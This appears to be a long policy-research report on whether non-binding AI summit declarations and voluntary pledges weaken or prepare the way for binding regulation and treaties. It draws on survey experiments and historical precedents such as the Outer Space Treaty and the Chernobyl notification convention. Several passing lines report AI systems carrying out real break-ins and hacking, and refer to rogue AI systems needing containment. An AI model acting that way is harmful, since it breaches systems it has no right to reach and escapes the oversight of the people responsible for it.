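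The comparison appears to be slight evidence against substitution. Britain and the United States had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, so their ministers could still take credit for those texts. Both signed again at New Delhi a year after refusing, which left little time to pass a complicated law. Their refusal and their inaction may also have had the same cause. The Trump administration disliked both international texts and binding rules, and Britain reportedly delayed its bill to stay close to American policy.

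### Elections, investors and lobbying

Elections may explain several of the changes better than declarations do. Labour's promise of binding rules and Trump's repeal of Biden's order both followed changes of government. Canada's government had proposed an AI law in June 2022, well before Bletchley, and the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. In Chile, two experts told Schwab and colleagues that the administration taking office in March 2026 had not supported the country's AI bill. One of them added that universities, companies and campaign groups had all opposed it at public hearings. But elections don't explain why Labour, which stayed in power in Britain, did not introduce its bill.

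Competition for investment explains that delay and helps explain why the EU acted when Britain did not. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that if Britain imposed requirements that developers did not already meet, they might leave its fairly small market. Leaving the EU market would cost them far more. A Canadian expert likewise attributed Canada's preference for sector-by-sector rules to the government's wish to commercialise AI. South Korea legislated even though this reasoning suggests it should have been reluctant, so market size is only part of the explanation.

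The evidence on lobbying mostly concerns access. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance, a few weeks before he announced one. Their meeting shows that companies influenced the summit, but not whether they wanted it instead of a law. A critic might conclude that they did, although the same three men also signed a public statement, released on 30 May, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and was likely to alarm legislators.

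Both these explanations and the critics' could be true. A minister who delays a bill for the sake of investment may still cite a summit when an MP asks about it. The declaration would then help excuse the delay, but it would have prolonged the delay only if it also weakened the pressure on the minister.

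## Whether voluntary pledges weaken demand for regulation

Declarations could take pressure off ministers by making people less keen on regulation. Researchers have tested a similar effect in survey experiments. They told people about voluntary efforts to protect the environment, usually by companies, and asked whether they still wanted the government to step in. Support for regulation fell a lot in some experiments, but barely changed or rose in others.

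### When a whole industry joins in

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, suspected that companies could use modest voluntary programmes to head off much stricter laws. They tested this on groups that often demand environmental regulation:

- 2,374 people with ties to the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group
- 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change
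- 1,708 American adults chosen to resemble the general public
- 923 government officials in 2015, and another 608 in 2016

Each person first read arguments for and against a strict rule, then said whether the government should adopt it. The rules included bans on plastic food packaging and on selling bluefin tuna, and a requirement that all new cars get at least 60 miles per gallon. The researchers then asked people to suppose that companies had voluntarily taken a less drastic step, and repeated the question.

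They varied whether all the companies in the industry took this step or only half did, and whether it was demanding or modest. For instance, car makers agreed to reach either 50 or 40 miles per gallon, and food companies agreed to use either 70 or 30 per cent recycled plastic.

The table shows the change in support for the strict rule, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures come from *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), and each range covers the first, second and third issues that people considered.

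| Group | All companies, demanding step | All companies, modest step | Half the companies, either step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signatories | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

The general public also wanted less regulation after reading about voluntary steps, especially when all the companies took part. But it made no difference whether the steps were demanding or modest.

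In the 2016 survey of officials, Malhotra and colleagues varied the share of companies taking part more finely. Support for regulation fell by only one or two points at 55 per cent participation, four or five at 75 per cent, and 7 to 11 at 95 per cent. It fell by 12 to 16 points when every company joined, so a few holdouts made a noticeable difference.

In a working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote that voluntary programmes had this effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published article, they wrote that the effect was strongest when all companies joined, which fits the data better. Half the participants read about the full-industry programme first, which probably made the half-industry one seem weak by comparison. Support fell by two to six points among those who read about the half-industry programme first.

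People may have been responding sensibly, because they had been asked to suppose that companies really took the steps. If every new car already did 50 miles per gallon, a law requiring 60 would achieve less, and a sensible person might want it less. It is more worrying that the public responded as strongly to modest steps as to demanding ones, because an industry could then reduce demand for a law without doing much.

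In a summary for general readers, Malhotra (2019) reported simulations in which supporters of regulation dominated in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when they all took modest steps and 4 per cent when they all took demanding ones. These figures are projections from survey answers, and nobody observed a law failing for this reason.

The results for officials matter most for AI, because critics worry mainly about ministers. But about three-quarters of the officials who responded in 2015 worked in local government, and only 9 per cent of those invited completed the survey. A town councillor has no say over national tuna sales and so risks nothing by changing their mind about a ban. Still, Malhotra and colleagues found that the effect varied little among local, state and federal officials.

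### A failed replication

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, a 2023 post by Kim, Macey and Underhill on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, described two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for companies' voluntary efforts of this kind. The experiments used real company publicity and the kinds of law that legislators were debating.

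In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and everyone gave an opinion on a law that would pay people to return bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. Some participants also learned that Coca-Cola either supported or opposed such a law (it has done both, in different places). The pledges made the company seem more moral and credible, but did not make it better at persuading people to share its position.

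The second experiment dealt with neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Kim and colleagues chose a subject that gets little attention, on which people might change their minds easily, and on which Malhotra's team had found the largest drop in support. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides, along with praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Their support for regulation was about three points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people who had not read the material.

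Kim and colleagues think that reading about Walmart's efforts affected support for regulation in two opposing ways. Participants who had read about them thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for it. They also thought that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support, as the lulling critique predicts. The first effect seems to have been slightly larger in this experiment.

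Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a manipulation check (a question that tests whether people took in the information as intended), support fell by less than two points out of 100, a drop that was only marginally significant. People who pass such a check may differ from those who fail it, so even this small drop is uncertain.

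*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) also found no drop in support for regulation. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, the researchers offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer did not reduce their political donations in support of climate regulation or their intention to vote for it, and may have raised them a little. A British version gave similar results. But both versions tested the chance to invest your own money, which is quite different from hearing that someone else has made a promise.

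### Telling people that a pledge is hollow

If people want less regulation because they overestimate a pledge, exposing the pledge as weak should make them want more regulation again. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about voluntary efforts by supermarkets to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell more electric cars. A third group read about the same efforts and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they were.

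People who read the accusation rated the companies' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective, on a seven-point scale, than people who read the neutral text. But they were no more likely than that group to support a law forcing companies to report on their efforts or a law drastically reducing the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars. Their support for compulsory reporting was 0.16 points higher than that of people who read only about the voluntary efforts, a barely significant difference.

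The effects differed between groups. People on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, wanted less regulation after reading about the voluntary efforts, and the accusation only brought their support back to about where it would otherwise have been. People on the right tended to want slightly more regulation after both texts. Kolcava did not assign people to these groups at random, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

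In both the Swiss and the American experiments, people who cared about the issue became less supportive of regulation when they read that companies were acting. This weakens the argument that campaigners' continued activity shows that pledges have made nobody complacent. Exposing weak pledges may not restore the lost support, because people can agree that a pledge is hollow without wanting a law any more than they did before.

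### Why the results differ

The two sets of results partly agree. The Coca-Cola and Walmart results each concern a single company, and Malhotra's team also found little effect when much of an industry stayed out. The results conflict over what happens when every company joins.

Repeating the question does not seem to explain the conflict. People who are asked the same question before and after receiving new information may change their answer because they guess that the researcher expects it. Malhotra and colleagues checked for this in March 2018 with two further experiments of about 2,000 people each, one on insecticides and one on tuna. Some participants answered the question only once, and the effects were about the same. Kim and colleagues asked the same people repeatedly in their replication and still found almost no effect.

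Timing might explain more. Most of the original answers date from 2013 to 2016, and companies' environmental promises were much more familiar by 2023. Kim and colleagues worried that participants might already believe companies were making such efforts, in which case reading about them would add little. People may also have grown more sceptical of the promises. The 2018 experiments still found the effect, though, so any such change would have had to happen fairly quickly.

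The replication also covered only the general public, and none of these later experiments retested activists or officials, who are closer to the people deciding whether an AI bill goes ahead. The best current guess for the public is a small effect in either direction. No outside team has confirmed the drop of about 11 points among officials, but nobody has refuted it either.

### When governments make the pledge

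These experiments on company pledges are an imperfect guide to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments made the promises. Climate policy is a closer comparison, since under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country chooses its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it.

*International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports survey experiments in the United States on whether voluntary pledges weaken demand for regulation. Support for policies to control emissions was much higher in scenarios where the American government had joined a non-binding international agreement. Joining therefore made people more willing to accept costly rules at home, the opposite of what the lulling critique predicts.

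Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) argue in *Do Pledges Bind?* that voters dislike politicians who back down from an international commitment. An emissions target gives voters a simple benchmark, so they can tell which politicians are not sticking to it and punish them.

The Bletchley Declaration gives voters no benchmark for judging whether governments have kept their pledges. The Seoul ministers' ambition on risk thresholds was closer to a target, but it was probably too obscure for voters to punish governments for missing it.

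The form of a pledge may also affect public opinion in other countries. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions, testing whether one government's pledge made people in other countries want more ambitious climate policy. Unconditional pledges had this effect, but promises to act if others act did not, although governments often prefer such promises when they fear falling behind rivals.

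For AI, this suggests that a government might build more support abroad by promising to test frontier models regardless of what its rivals do. The Bletchley Declaration contains no commitment that definite.

### From plastic and climate to AI

None of the experiments described here were about AI, and AI differs from the topics they covered in ways that could change the result in either direction.

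People know more about plastic waste than about loss of control over AI. Kolcava suggests that opinions on familiar subjects are hard to shift because people have already heard the arguments. Opinions on frontier AI may be easier to change, so a declaration might have a larger effect than Walmart's publicity did, but it could make people want either more regulation or less.

A declaration can also alarm people. When 28 governments say that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", some people may take the danger seriously for the first time. Kim and colleagues list a change in how serious the problem seems as one way a voluntary effort could affect support for regulation. For AI, this change would tend to increase support. It is probably more important for AI than for plastic bottles, because people already know that bottles are a problem without Coca-Cola telling them.

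The broad support that defenders value most in a declaration could also reduce demand for a law. If people respond to declarations as Malhotra's participants responded to company programmes, a text that every major power endorses would reassure them more than one with prominent holdouts. Bletchley would then be more likely to weaken demand for regulation than the 2025 Paris statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

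But the participants in those experiments had to assume that companies would keep their word and that doing so would solve part of the problem. The Bletchley Declaration described no comparable step, so a voter who read it carefully would have less reason to drop their support for regulation. Few voters will have read it, though, and those who saw only a headline might well assume that governments had agreed on more than they had.

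Polls taken before and after a summit would be a weak test of whether voluntary pledges reduce demand for AI regulation. Suppose support for regulation rose by five points in the year after the Bletchley summit. The summit might have caused the rise, or had no effect while worry about chatbots increased support, or held support down when it would otherwise have risen by ten points. General questions about regulation also tend to measure whether people like the idea, while ministers care more about whether it will affect how anyone votes.

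### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to the company experiments than the Bletchley Declaration is. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

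Whether the accord counts as an industry-wide promise depends on which companies people think of as the industry. The six signatories include several of the best-known developers, and a voter might reasonably assume that no others matter. A well-informed official might see large gaps, because no Chinese company signed and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. In the 2016 survey, gaps of that kind removed most of the effect.

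The accord also asks people to trust promises about process. An external auditor could make the promises more credible, but unlike a fleet of cars that already does 50 miles per gallon, an audit requires people to believe that the auditor is independent and that the company will act on the findings. Several of the six have already fallen short of their Seoul commitments or weakened their own safety policies, which gives people who follow the subject a reason to doubt these promises.

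On 13 October, two weeks after the signing, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter arguing that the industry's voluntary commitments are not enough. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of a Reuters story, named the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among them.

The scientists were mainly worried about AI systems capable of hacking. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing such systems and keep a register of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

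The scientists still saw a role for voluntary action. They asked organisations that build or test these models to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments worked on a formal system. Like Bengio in his earlier comments on the Seoul pledge, they treated voluntary steps as a stopgap. This is sensible if the stopgap doesn't weaken demand for the formal system, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

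If Kolcava's results apply here, the letter may persuade people that the accord is weak without increasing their support for a law. However, the letter differs from a greenwashing accusation because it proposes an alternative. It also followed real break-ins by AI systems, which probably influenced opinion more than either document did.

We can learn little about the accord's effect from how legislators have behaved since. In Britain, Narayan's October amendment deals with AI incidents and Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence. Neither politician seems to have thought the accord made his proposal unnecessary. But British politicians have less reason than members of Congress to treat an agreement with the American president as a substitute for their own laws, and Sobel introduced his bill before the accord.

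Four days before the scientists' letter, Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy at the European Commission, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report. Her case against further rules relied on a binding law rather than a pledge. A law can therefore be used to argue against doing more, just as a pledge can, though the AI Act at least lets regulators fine developers in the meantime.

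## How often declarations in other fields led to treaties

Survey experiments show how people react to a pledge within minutes, but a declaration may take decades to affect the law, so older declarations are a better test of the stepping-stone claim. Several times, governments have agreed on a non-binding text and later adopted a treaty on the same subject, though the text was not always the reason for the treaty.

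### Outer space and human rights

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for activities in space, including that every country may explore space and none may claim the Moon as its territory. The Assembly approved the text of the Outer Space Treaty three years later, and the treaty entered into force in October 1967. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), describes the treaty as "largely based on" the declaration, with a few new provisions.

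After the declaration, the UN's committee on outer space spent two years on other matters, such as liability for damage and help for astronauts in distress, according to a chronology in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*. The Assembly did not ask it to consider a treaty on general principles until December 1965. The Soviet Union and the United States submitted drafts the following June, and the committee's legal experts settled most of the text in under five weeks of meetings.

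The Outer Space Treaty was negotiated quickly because both superpowers wanted it. They were racing to the Moon, and neither could be sure the other wouldn't arrive first and claim it. They had also already argued over the principles in the 1963 declaration. Kolosov (1997), a Russian professor of international law, writes that most provisions of a Soviet draft of June 1962 went into that declaration. But the treaty's main arms control clause, which bans stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, came from a separate resolution.

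Human rights treaties took much longer. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 and two binding covenants in December 1966, and the covenants took effect only in 1976. The UN Commission on Human Rights had planned a declaration and a treaty together from 1947 and could finish the declaration sooner, so governments did not get the idea of a treaty from the declaration.

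Cold War disputes then slowed the treaty. Western governments cared most about civil and political rights, while the Soviet bloc stressed economic and social ones, and in 1952 the Assembly decided to split the treaty in two. The United States announced in 1953 that it would not join, and other governments carried on without it. It ratified the covenant on civil and political rights in 1992 but has never ratified the other. The declaration may have made the 18-year wait easier to tolerate, but the covenants might have taken even longer if governments had not already agreed on a list of rights.

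### Hazardous chemicals and nuclear accidents

In the 1980s companies were exporting pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries that could not easily check what was arriving. The UN's food agency issued a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and its environment programme issued guidelines on trade in chemicals two years later. In 1989 the two agencies added a procedure called prior informed consent:

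1. The agencies send importing countries information about a chemical that other governments have banned or severely restricted.
2. Each importing country decides whether to accept future shipments.
3. The agencies circulate these decisions.
4. Exporting governments make sure that their companies respect them.

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made essentially this procedure binding, nine years after the voluntary version began. At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments had set a target of full participation by 2000, possibly through a binding instrument. The negotiations took only about two years because officials had already run the scheme and knew what it would require of them. The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it.

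The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines in January 1985 on which nuclear accidents a country should report to its neighbours, and what it should tell them. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. The Soviet government did not alert other countries. Two days later, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Moscow announced the accident that evening.

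Government experts drafted a convention on early notification in about four weeks that summer, using the guidelines as a starting point. Governments adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The guidelines had failed as protection because the Soviet Union did not follow them when the accident happened, but they gave the experts a text to work from once the accident had changed governments' minds.

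The nuclear powers also gave up little by agreeing. The convention requires a country to report an accident that could affect people's safety in another country, but it sets no numerical threshold and lets countries choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

### Forests and autonomous weapons

The United States and other rich countries wanted a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused, because they saw it as outside control over their own resources. Governments settled for the non-binding Forest Principles. They have discussed forests at the UN almost continuously since 1995, and in 2007 they agreed on another non-binding text. After 34 years there is still no global forest treaty. Governments wrote the Forest Principles because they could not agree on a treaty, so the principles probably didn't displace one.

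It is still unclear whether declarations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, will lead to a treaty. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a category of weapon such as blinding lasers. In November 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles but, as the Arms Control Association reported, could not agree to start work on a legal instrument. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) officially made the principles an interim step by instructing a group of government experts to use them as a basis for further recommendations.

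*Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, found little in the principles that could serve as a basis for further work. The first principle says that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, which no government had denied. Another calls for "human-machine interaction" that ensures weapons comply with the law, but gives little guidance on how much control a person must have.

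France and Germany also presented the same 11 principles elsewhere as a political declaration. In Article 36's view, this let them argue that they had kept an earlier promise to work for such a declaration, without changing the content. They took credit for a text that commits them to little, but this doesn't show that either government would otherwise have pushed for a treaty.

The experts' later texts were more precise. In 2021 they considered a binding instrument, a political declaration or no new law, but reached no consensus (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 governments asked them for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By December 2025 they had provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and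 technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). In September 2026 the CCW's parties accepted a non-binding set of elements (The News International, *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then tried to turn the elements into law. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates stronger international law. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution in a General Assembly committee (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The Red Cross, which wants a treaty, described the resolution as a call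 to negotiate an instrument.

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a weaker result. The parties agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

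The experts may still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had decided it was enough to talk "for the 14th year". Seven years after endorsing the principles, governments have neither concluded a treaty nor agreed to negotiate one.

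### What differed between the cases

Four conditions could explain why some of these texts became treaties: support from powerful states, an accident, a standing body where governments could negotiate, and a text precise enough to turn into rules.

| Non-binding text | Years until governments adopted a treaty | Position of powerful states | Triggering accident | Standing body | Precise text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
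| Outer space, 1963 | 3 | Both superpowers in favour | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Human rights, 1948 | 18 | Divided | No | Yes | Partly |
| Chemicals, 1989 | 9 | Mostly in favour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear accidents, 1985 | Under 2 | In favour after Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forests, 1992 | None after 34 | Rich states in favour, major forest states against | No | Yes, from 1995 | No |
| Autonomous weapons, 2019 | None after 7 | United States and Russia against | No | Yes | Not in 2019; more so by 2026 |

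All six subjects had a standing body, so having one does not explain why only some declarations led to treaties, though it may still be necessary. The UN's space committee also drafted the Moon Agreement of 1979, which no country that launches its own astronauts has ratified. That committee worked by consensus, as the CCW does, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain the deadlock over autonomous weapons, because the rule matters when a government is determined to block an agreement.

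Support from powerful states explains more, but a treaty seems to depend most on the countries that control whatever it would restrict, such as rockets, reactors or weapons. The United States wanted a forest treaty and did not get one, because other countries had the forests. The human rights covenants are an exception, because a government could accept duties towards its own people without American participation, and those duties were worth having even if other governments stayed out.

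Precise wording seems to affect how fast states negotiate a treaty more than whether they are willing to agree to one. Negotiators finished the treaties on chemicals and nuclear accidents quickly because they could start from a worked-out procedure. The text on autonomous weapons also became more precise, but American and Russian officials responded by trying to weaken it, according to Løvold.

Only one of the four treaties followed an accident. For an accident to lead to a treaty, it probably has to expose a problem that governments can fix without giving up much. Chernobyl showed that countries needed prompt warnings, which require little of governments. Reports have linked autonomous weapons to civilian deaths in Ukraine, but governments that expect a military advantage from these weapons have a strong reason to keep them.

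### Why famous successes overstate the rate

The UN's space committee provides a small but complete set of cases. Its work has led the General Assembly to adopt five declarations or sets of principles on space, and only the first, from 1963, became a treaty. The other four cover satellite television (1982), remote sensing (1986), nuclear power sources (1992) and international cooperation (1996). People looking for precedents tend to remember the declarations that became treaties, so citing the 1963 declaration alone would make that outcome look more common than it was.

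Human rights declarations have done better. The table shows six that the UN followed with treaties.

| Subject | Declaration | Treaty adopted | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1963 | 1965 | 2 |
| Torture | 1975 | 1984 | 9 |
| Discrimination against women | 1967 | 1979 | 12 |
| Enforced disappearance | 1992 | 2006 | 14 |
| Human rights in general | 1948 | 1966 | 18 |
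| Rights of the child | 1959 | 1989 | 30 |

The UN has not followed its declarations on religious intolerance (1981), minorities (1992), violence against women (1993), human rights defenders (1998) or indigenous peoples (2007) with treaties of their own. So six of 11 well-known declarations led to treaties. The true rate is probably lower, because the list leaves out many obscure declarations. Human rights is also an unusually favourable field for treaties, with permanent UN bodies and campaigners who have pressed for them for decades.

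Counting recent declarations as failures would be the opposite error. Only one of the six human rights declarations in the table had led to a treaty within seven years, so the 2019 principles on autonomous weapons could still lead to one at a normal pace. The Bletchley Declaration is three years old, so we would not expect a treaty based on it yet, even if it eventually led to one.

Legal scholars have mostly studied individual cases, and there seems to be no count across all fields of how often non-binding texts become treaties. Reliance on well-known cases may be one reason Shaffer and Pollack found earlier writing on soft law too optimistic. Even a complete count would not show that the declarations caused the treaties. The Soviet Union and the United States might have agreed on a space treaty in 1966 without the earlier text, though they would have had more drafting to do.

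### The AI texts and the four conditions

In terms of where powerful states stand, AI is closer to forests and autonomous weapons than to outer space, because the United States hosts many of the leading developers and rejects binding international rules. But governments do change their positions. Within five months of concealing a nuclear accident, the Soviet Union accepted a duty to report future ones.

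The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much smaller shock than Chernobyl, and governments had no equivalent of the IAEA's guidelines ready. The leaders at Seoul had mentioned monitoring AI incidents but had not defined an incident or decided who should report it, to whom and how soon. A duty to notify other countries of serious incidents might be among the easier AI rules to agree on, because it would not stop anyone from building a model. Governments could prepare by writing and testing a voluntary version first, as they did for chemicals.

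The AI summits have no standing body to negotiate a treaty, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI meets for no more than two days a year. The seven countries that wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons asked for 25 days of meetings on that subject alone, after years of preparation.

The Bletchley Declaration is imprecise like the 2019 weapons principles, and both mainly record what governments already believed. The Seoul commitments are more like the chemicals scheme because they set out a procedure. But companies carry out that procedure and choose their own thresholds, so a treaty would need to set common thresholds and specify what governments must do when a company crosses one.

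These comparisons are not enough to estimate how likely an AI treaty is, because there are only six cases and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the outcomes are known. The conditions can also change if governments move to another forum. Some observers want countries to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, according to The Express Tribune. Canada did this for landmines in 1996, after disappointing talks under the same convention, and willing governments signed a treaty the next year without the United States, Russia or China. Those governments had their own mines to give up, but most countries that might join an AI treaty have no frontier developer to restrain.

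## What evidence could settle the dispute

Critics, defenders and people who think no treaty was on offer can all explain why there are many declarations and few laws. To decide between their positions, researchers need to look for evidence that one position predicts and the others do not.

### What each position predicts

| Observation | Critics: declarations substitute for rules | Defenders: declarations are stepping stones | Third view: there was nothing to displace |
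|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers citing a declaration as a reason not to legislate | They do so in private as well as in speeches, then drop a bill they were preparing | They rarely do so, and more often cite it in support of a bill | They may do so in speeches, but had already decided for other reasons |
| Statutes citing a declaration as a source | Rare, and only in preambles | Common, including in clauses that impose duties | Occasional, with no effect on what the law requires |
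| Legislative time after signature | Longer than in similar countries that did not sign | Shorter | About the same |
| Public concern after summits | Falls, or rises less than it would have | Holds steady or rises | Follows incidents and new products, not summits |
| Treaty proposals before summits | Governments set a serious one aside in favour of a declaration | Governments had none, but develop one from the declaration's terms | The leading AI states would have rejected any proposal |

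The evidence in the first row would be the most useful, because it comes closest to showing cause and effect. Evidence about public concern would be less useful. A fall in concern after a summit would support Perle's version of the critique, but ministers could still be using declarations as an excuse even if concern did not fall.

Researchers should measure legislative time from when a government first proposes a law, then check whether progress sped up or slowed down after the government signed a declaration. The EU adopted its AI Act seven months after the Bletchley summit, which looks fast only if we ignore the two and a half years of work before it.

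### Cabinet papers and interviews

To find out why a government delayed a binding rule, researchers could reconstruct the decision week by week. They would choose a rule the government had planned, such as Britain's narrow testing bill or Australia's mandatory guardrails. They would then establish what options officials gave the minister, what their reasons were, and whether anyone mentioned a summit.

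The best evidence for the critics would be written advice, dated before the delay, that a declaration had made the bill less urgent. A later speech would be weaker evidence, because ministers choose reasons that sound good in public. Government papers that never mentioned a summit would count against the critics, but only modestly, because civil servants seldom record that good publicity has made a bill less urgent.

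Britain normally opens government records after 20 years, so most papers on the Bletchley summit will stay closed until the 2040s. Freedom of information requests may produce some of them sooner, though departments can often withhold advice on policy.

Researchers can start interviews now, because Sunak, Starmer and Husic have all left the posts in which they dealt with these laws, as have many of their advisers. Former ministers can speak more freely, but they also have reputations to protect, and most would rather say that they were waiting for evidence than that a summit had reduced the pressure to legislate. Researchers should therefore interview the officials who drafted the bills separately and ask for dated notes.

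The same interviews could test the third view. American officials who prepared for Bletchley should know whether anyone proposed binding limits on frontier developers and how their government responded. Chinese officials would know about their own side, but are less likely to talk.

Parliamentary debates would be an even easier place to start because they are already public. Researchers could find every time a minister mentioned Bletchley or Seoul and record whether the minister was arguing for or against a law.

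### Following words from declarations into bills

If declarations supply language for laws, some of it should turn up in bills. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, developed a way to search for shared language among nearly 29,000 versions of bills in the US Congress. They split the bills into sections and compared them as follows:

1. A program finds a run of ten words that two sections share.
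2. It extends the match, raising a score when the next character agrees and lowering it when it does not.
3. The researchers keep high-scoring matches that contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", because such words usually accompany a grant of legal authority.
4. They remove boilerplate, such as standard clauses that require reports.

In a test against human judgement, an early version of the method found 97 per cent of the policy ideas that bills shared with the 2010 health care law. But about a third of the matches it flagged were false alarms, mostly boilerplate.

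*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of 1,804 American AI bills with model bills that outside groups had circulated, and found that the proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 closely resembled a civil rights organisation's model bill. Researchers could compare AI bills in signatory countries with the Bletchley and Seoul texts in the same way.

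Researchers would need a control, because declarations borrow from older documents. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that principles such as explainability and reliability became notably more common in national AI strategies after 2020, so governments' vocabulary was probably converging before Bletchley. A shared phrase should therefore count as evidence only if it does not appear in earlier OECD or EU texts. Golpayegani and colleagues have published a collection of 13 international AI documents that could supply the older wording. Researchers would have to exclude those published after Bletchley and use the 2019 version of the OECD recommendation, which the OECD revised in 2023–24.

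Researchers should also run the search on bills written before the summit. Any matches in those bills cannot come from the declaration, so they would show how often the method wrongly detects influence.

Even a phrase that passes both checks may have reached a law indirectly. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that a Massachusetts bill on catastrophic AI risks reproduces California's text. If California had taken a phrase from a summit, Massachusetts would appear to have done so too. Influence can also run the other way, as Wilkerson and colleagues warn, because officials may put language from a draft law into a declaration. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists that governments publish of their own AI systems, argues that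 researchers need evidence of a link, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance, in addition to similar wording.

The EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration share a 14-word phrase, which is long enough for the program to find. The researchers would probably discard it, though, because it contains none of the words in step 3. They would be right to do so if they wanted to know whether declarations affect legal duties, since the phrase is in a recital that imposes none.

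Finding little reuse of declaration wording in national laws would be only weak evidence against the defenders. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 bills, found that states rarely copied from each other and that when they did, they mostly copied definitions. If American states seldom share wording, we should not expect the Kenyan or Japanese parliament to take much from a summit text. Translation also hides borrowing. Pham and colleagues left out Puerto Rico's bills because their tools could not handle Spanish, and many of the Bletchley governments legislate in languages other than English.

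### Comparing signatories with other countries

Another approach is to count how many signatories had binding rules on frontier AI before and after signing, then subtract the change over the same period in countries that did not sign. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. The numbers in the next two tables are invented.

| Invented example | With binding rules before | With binding rules after | Change |
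|---|---|---|---|
| 30 signatories | 3 (10%) | 9 (30%) | +20 points |
| 30 non-signatories | 0 (0%) | 3 (10%) | +10 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +10 points |

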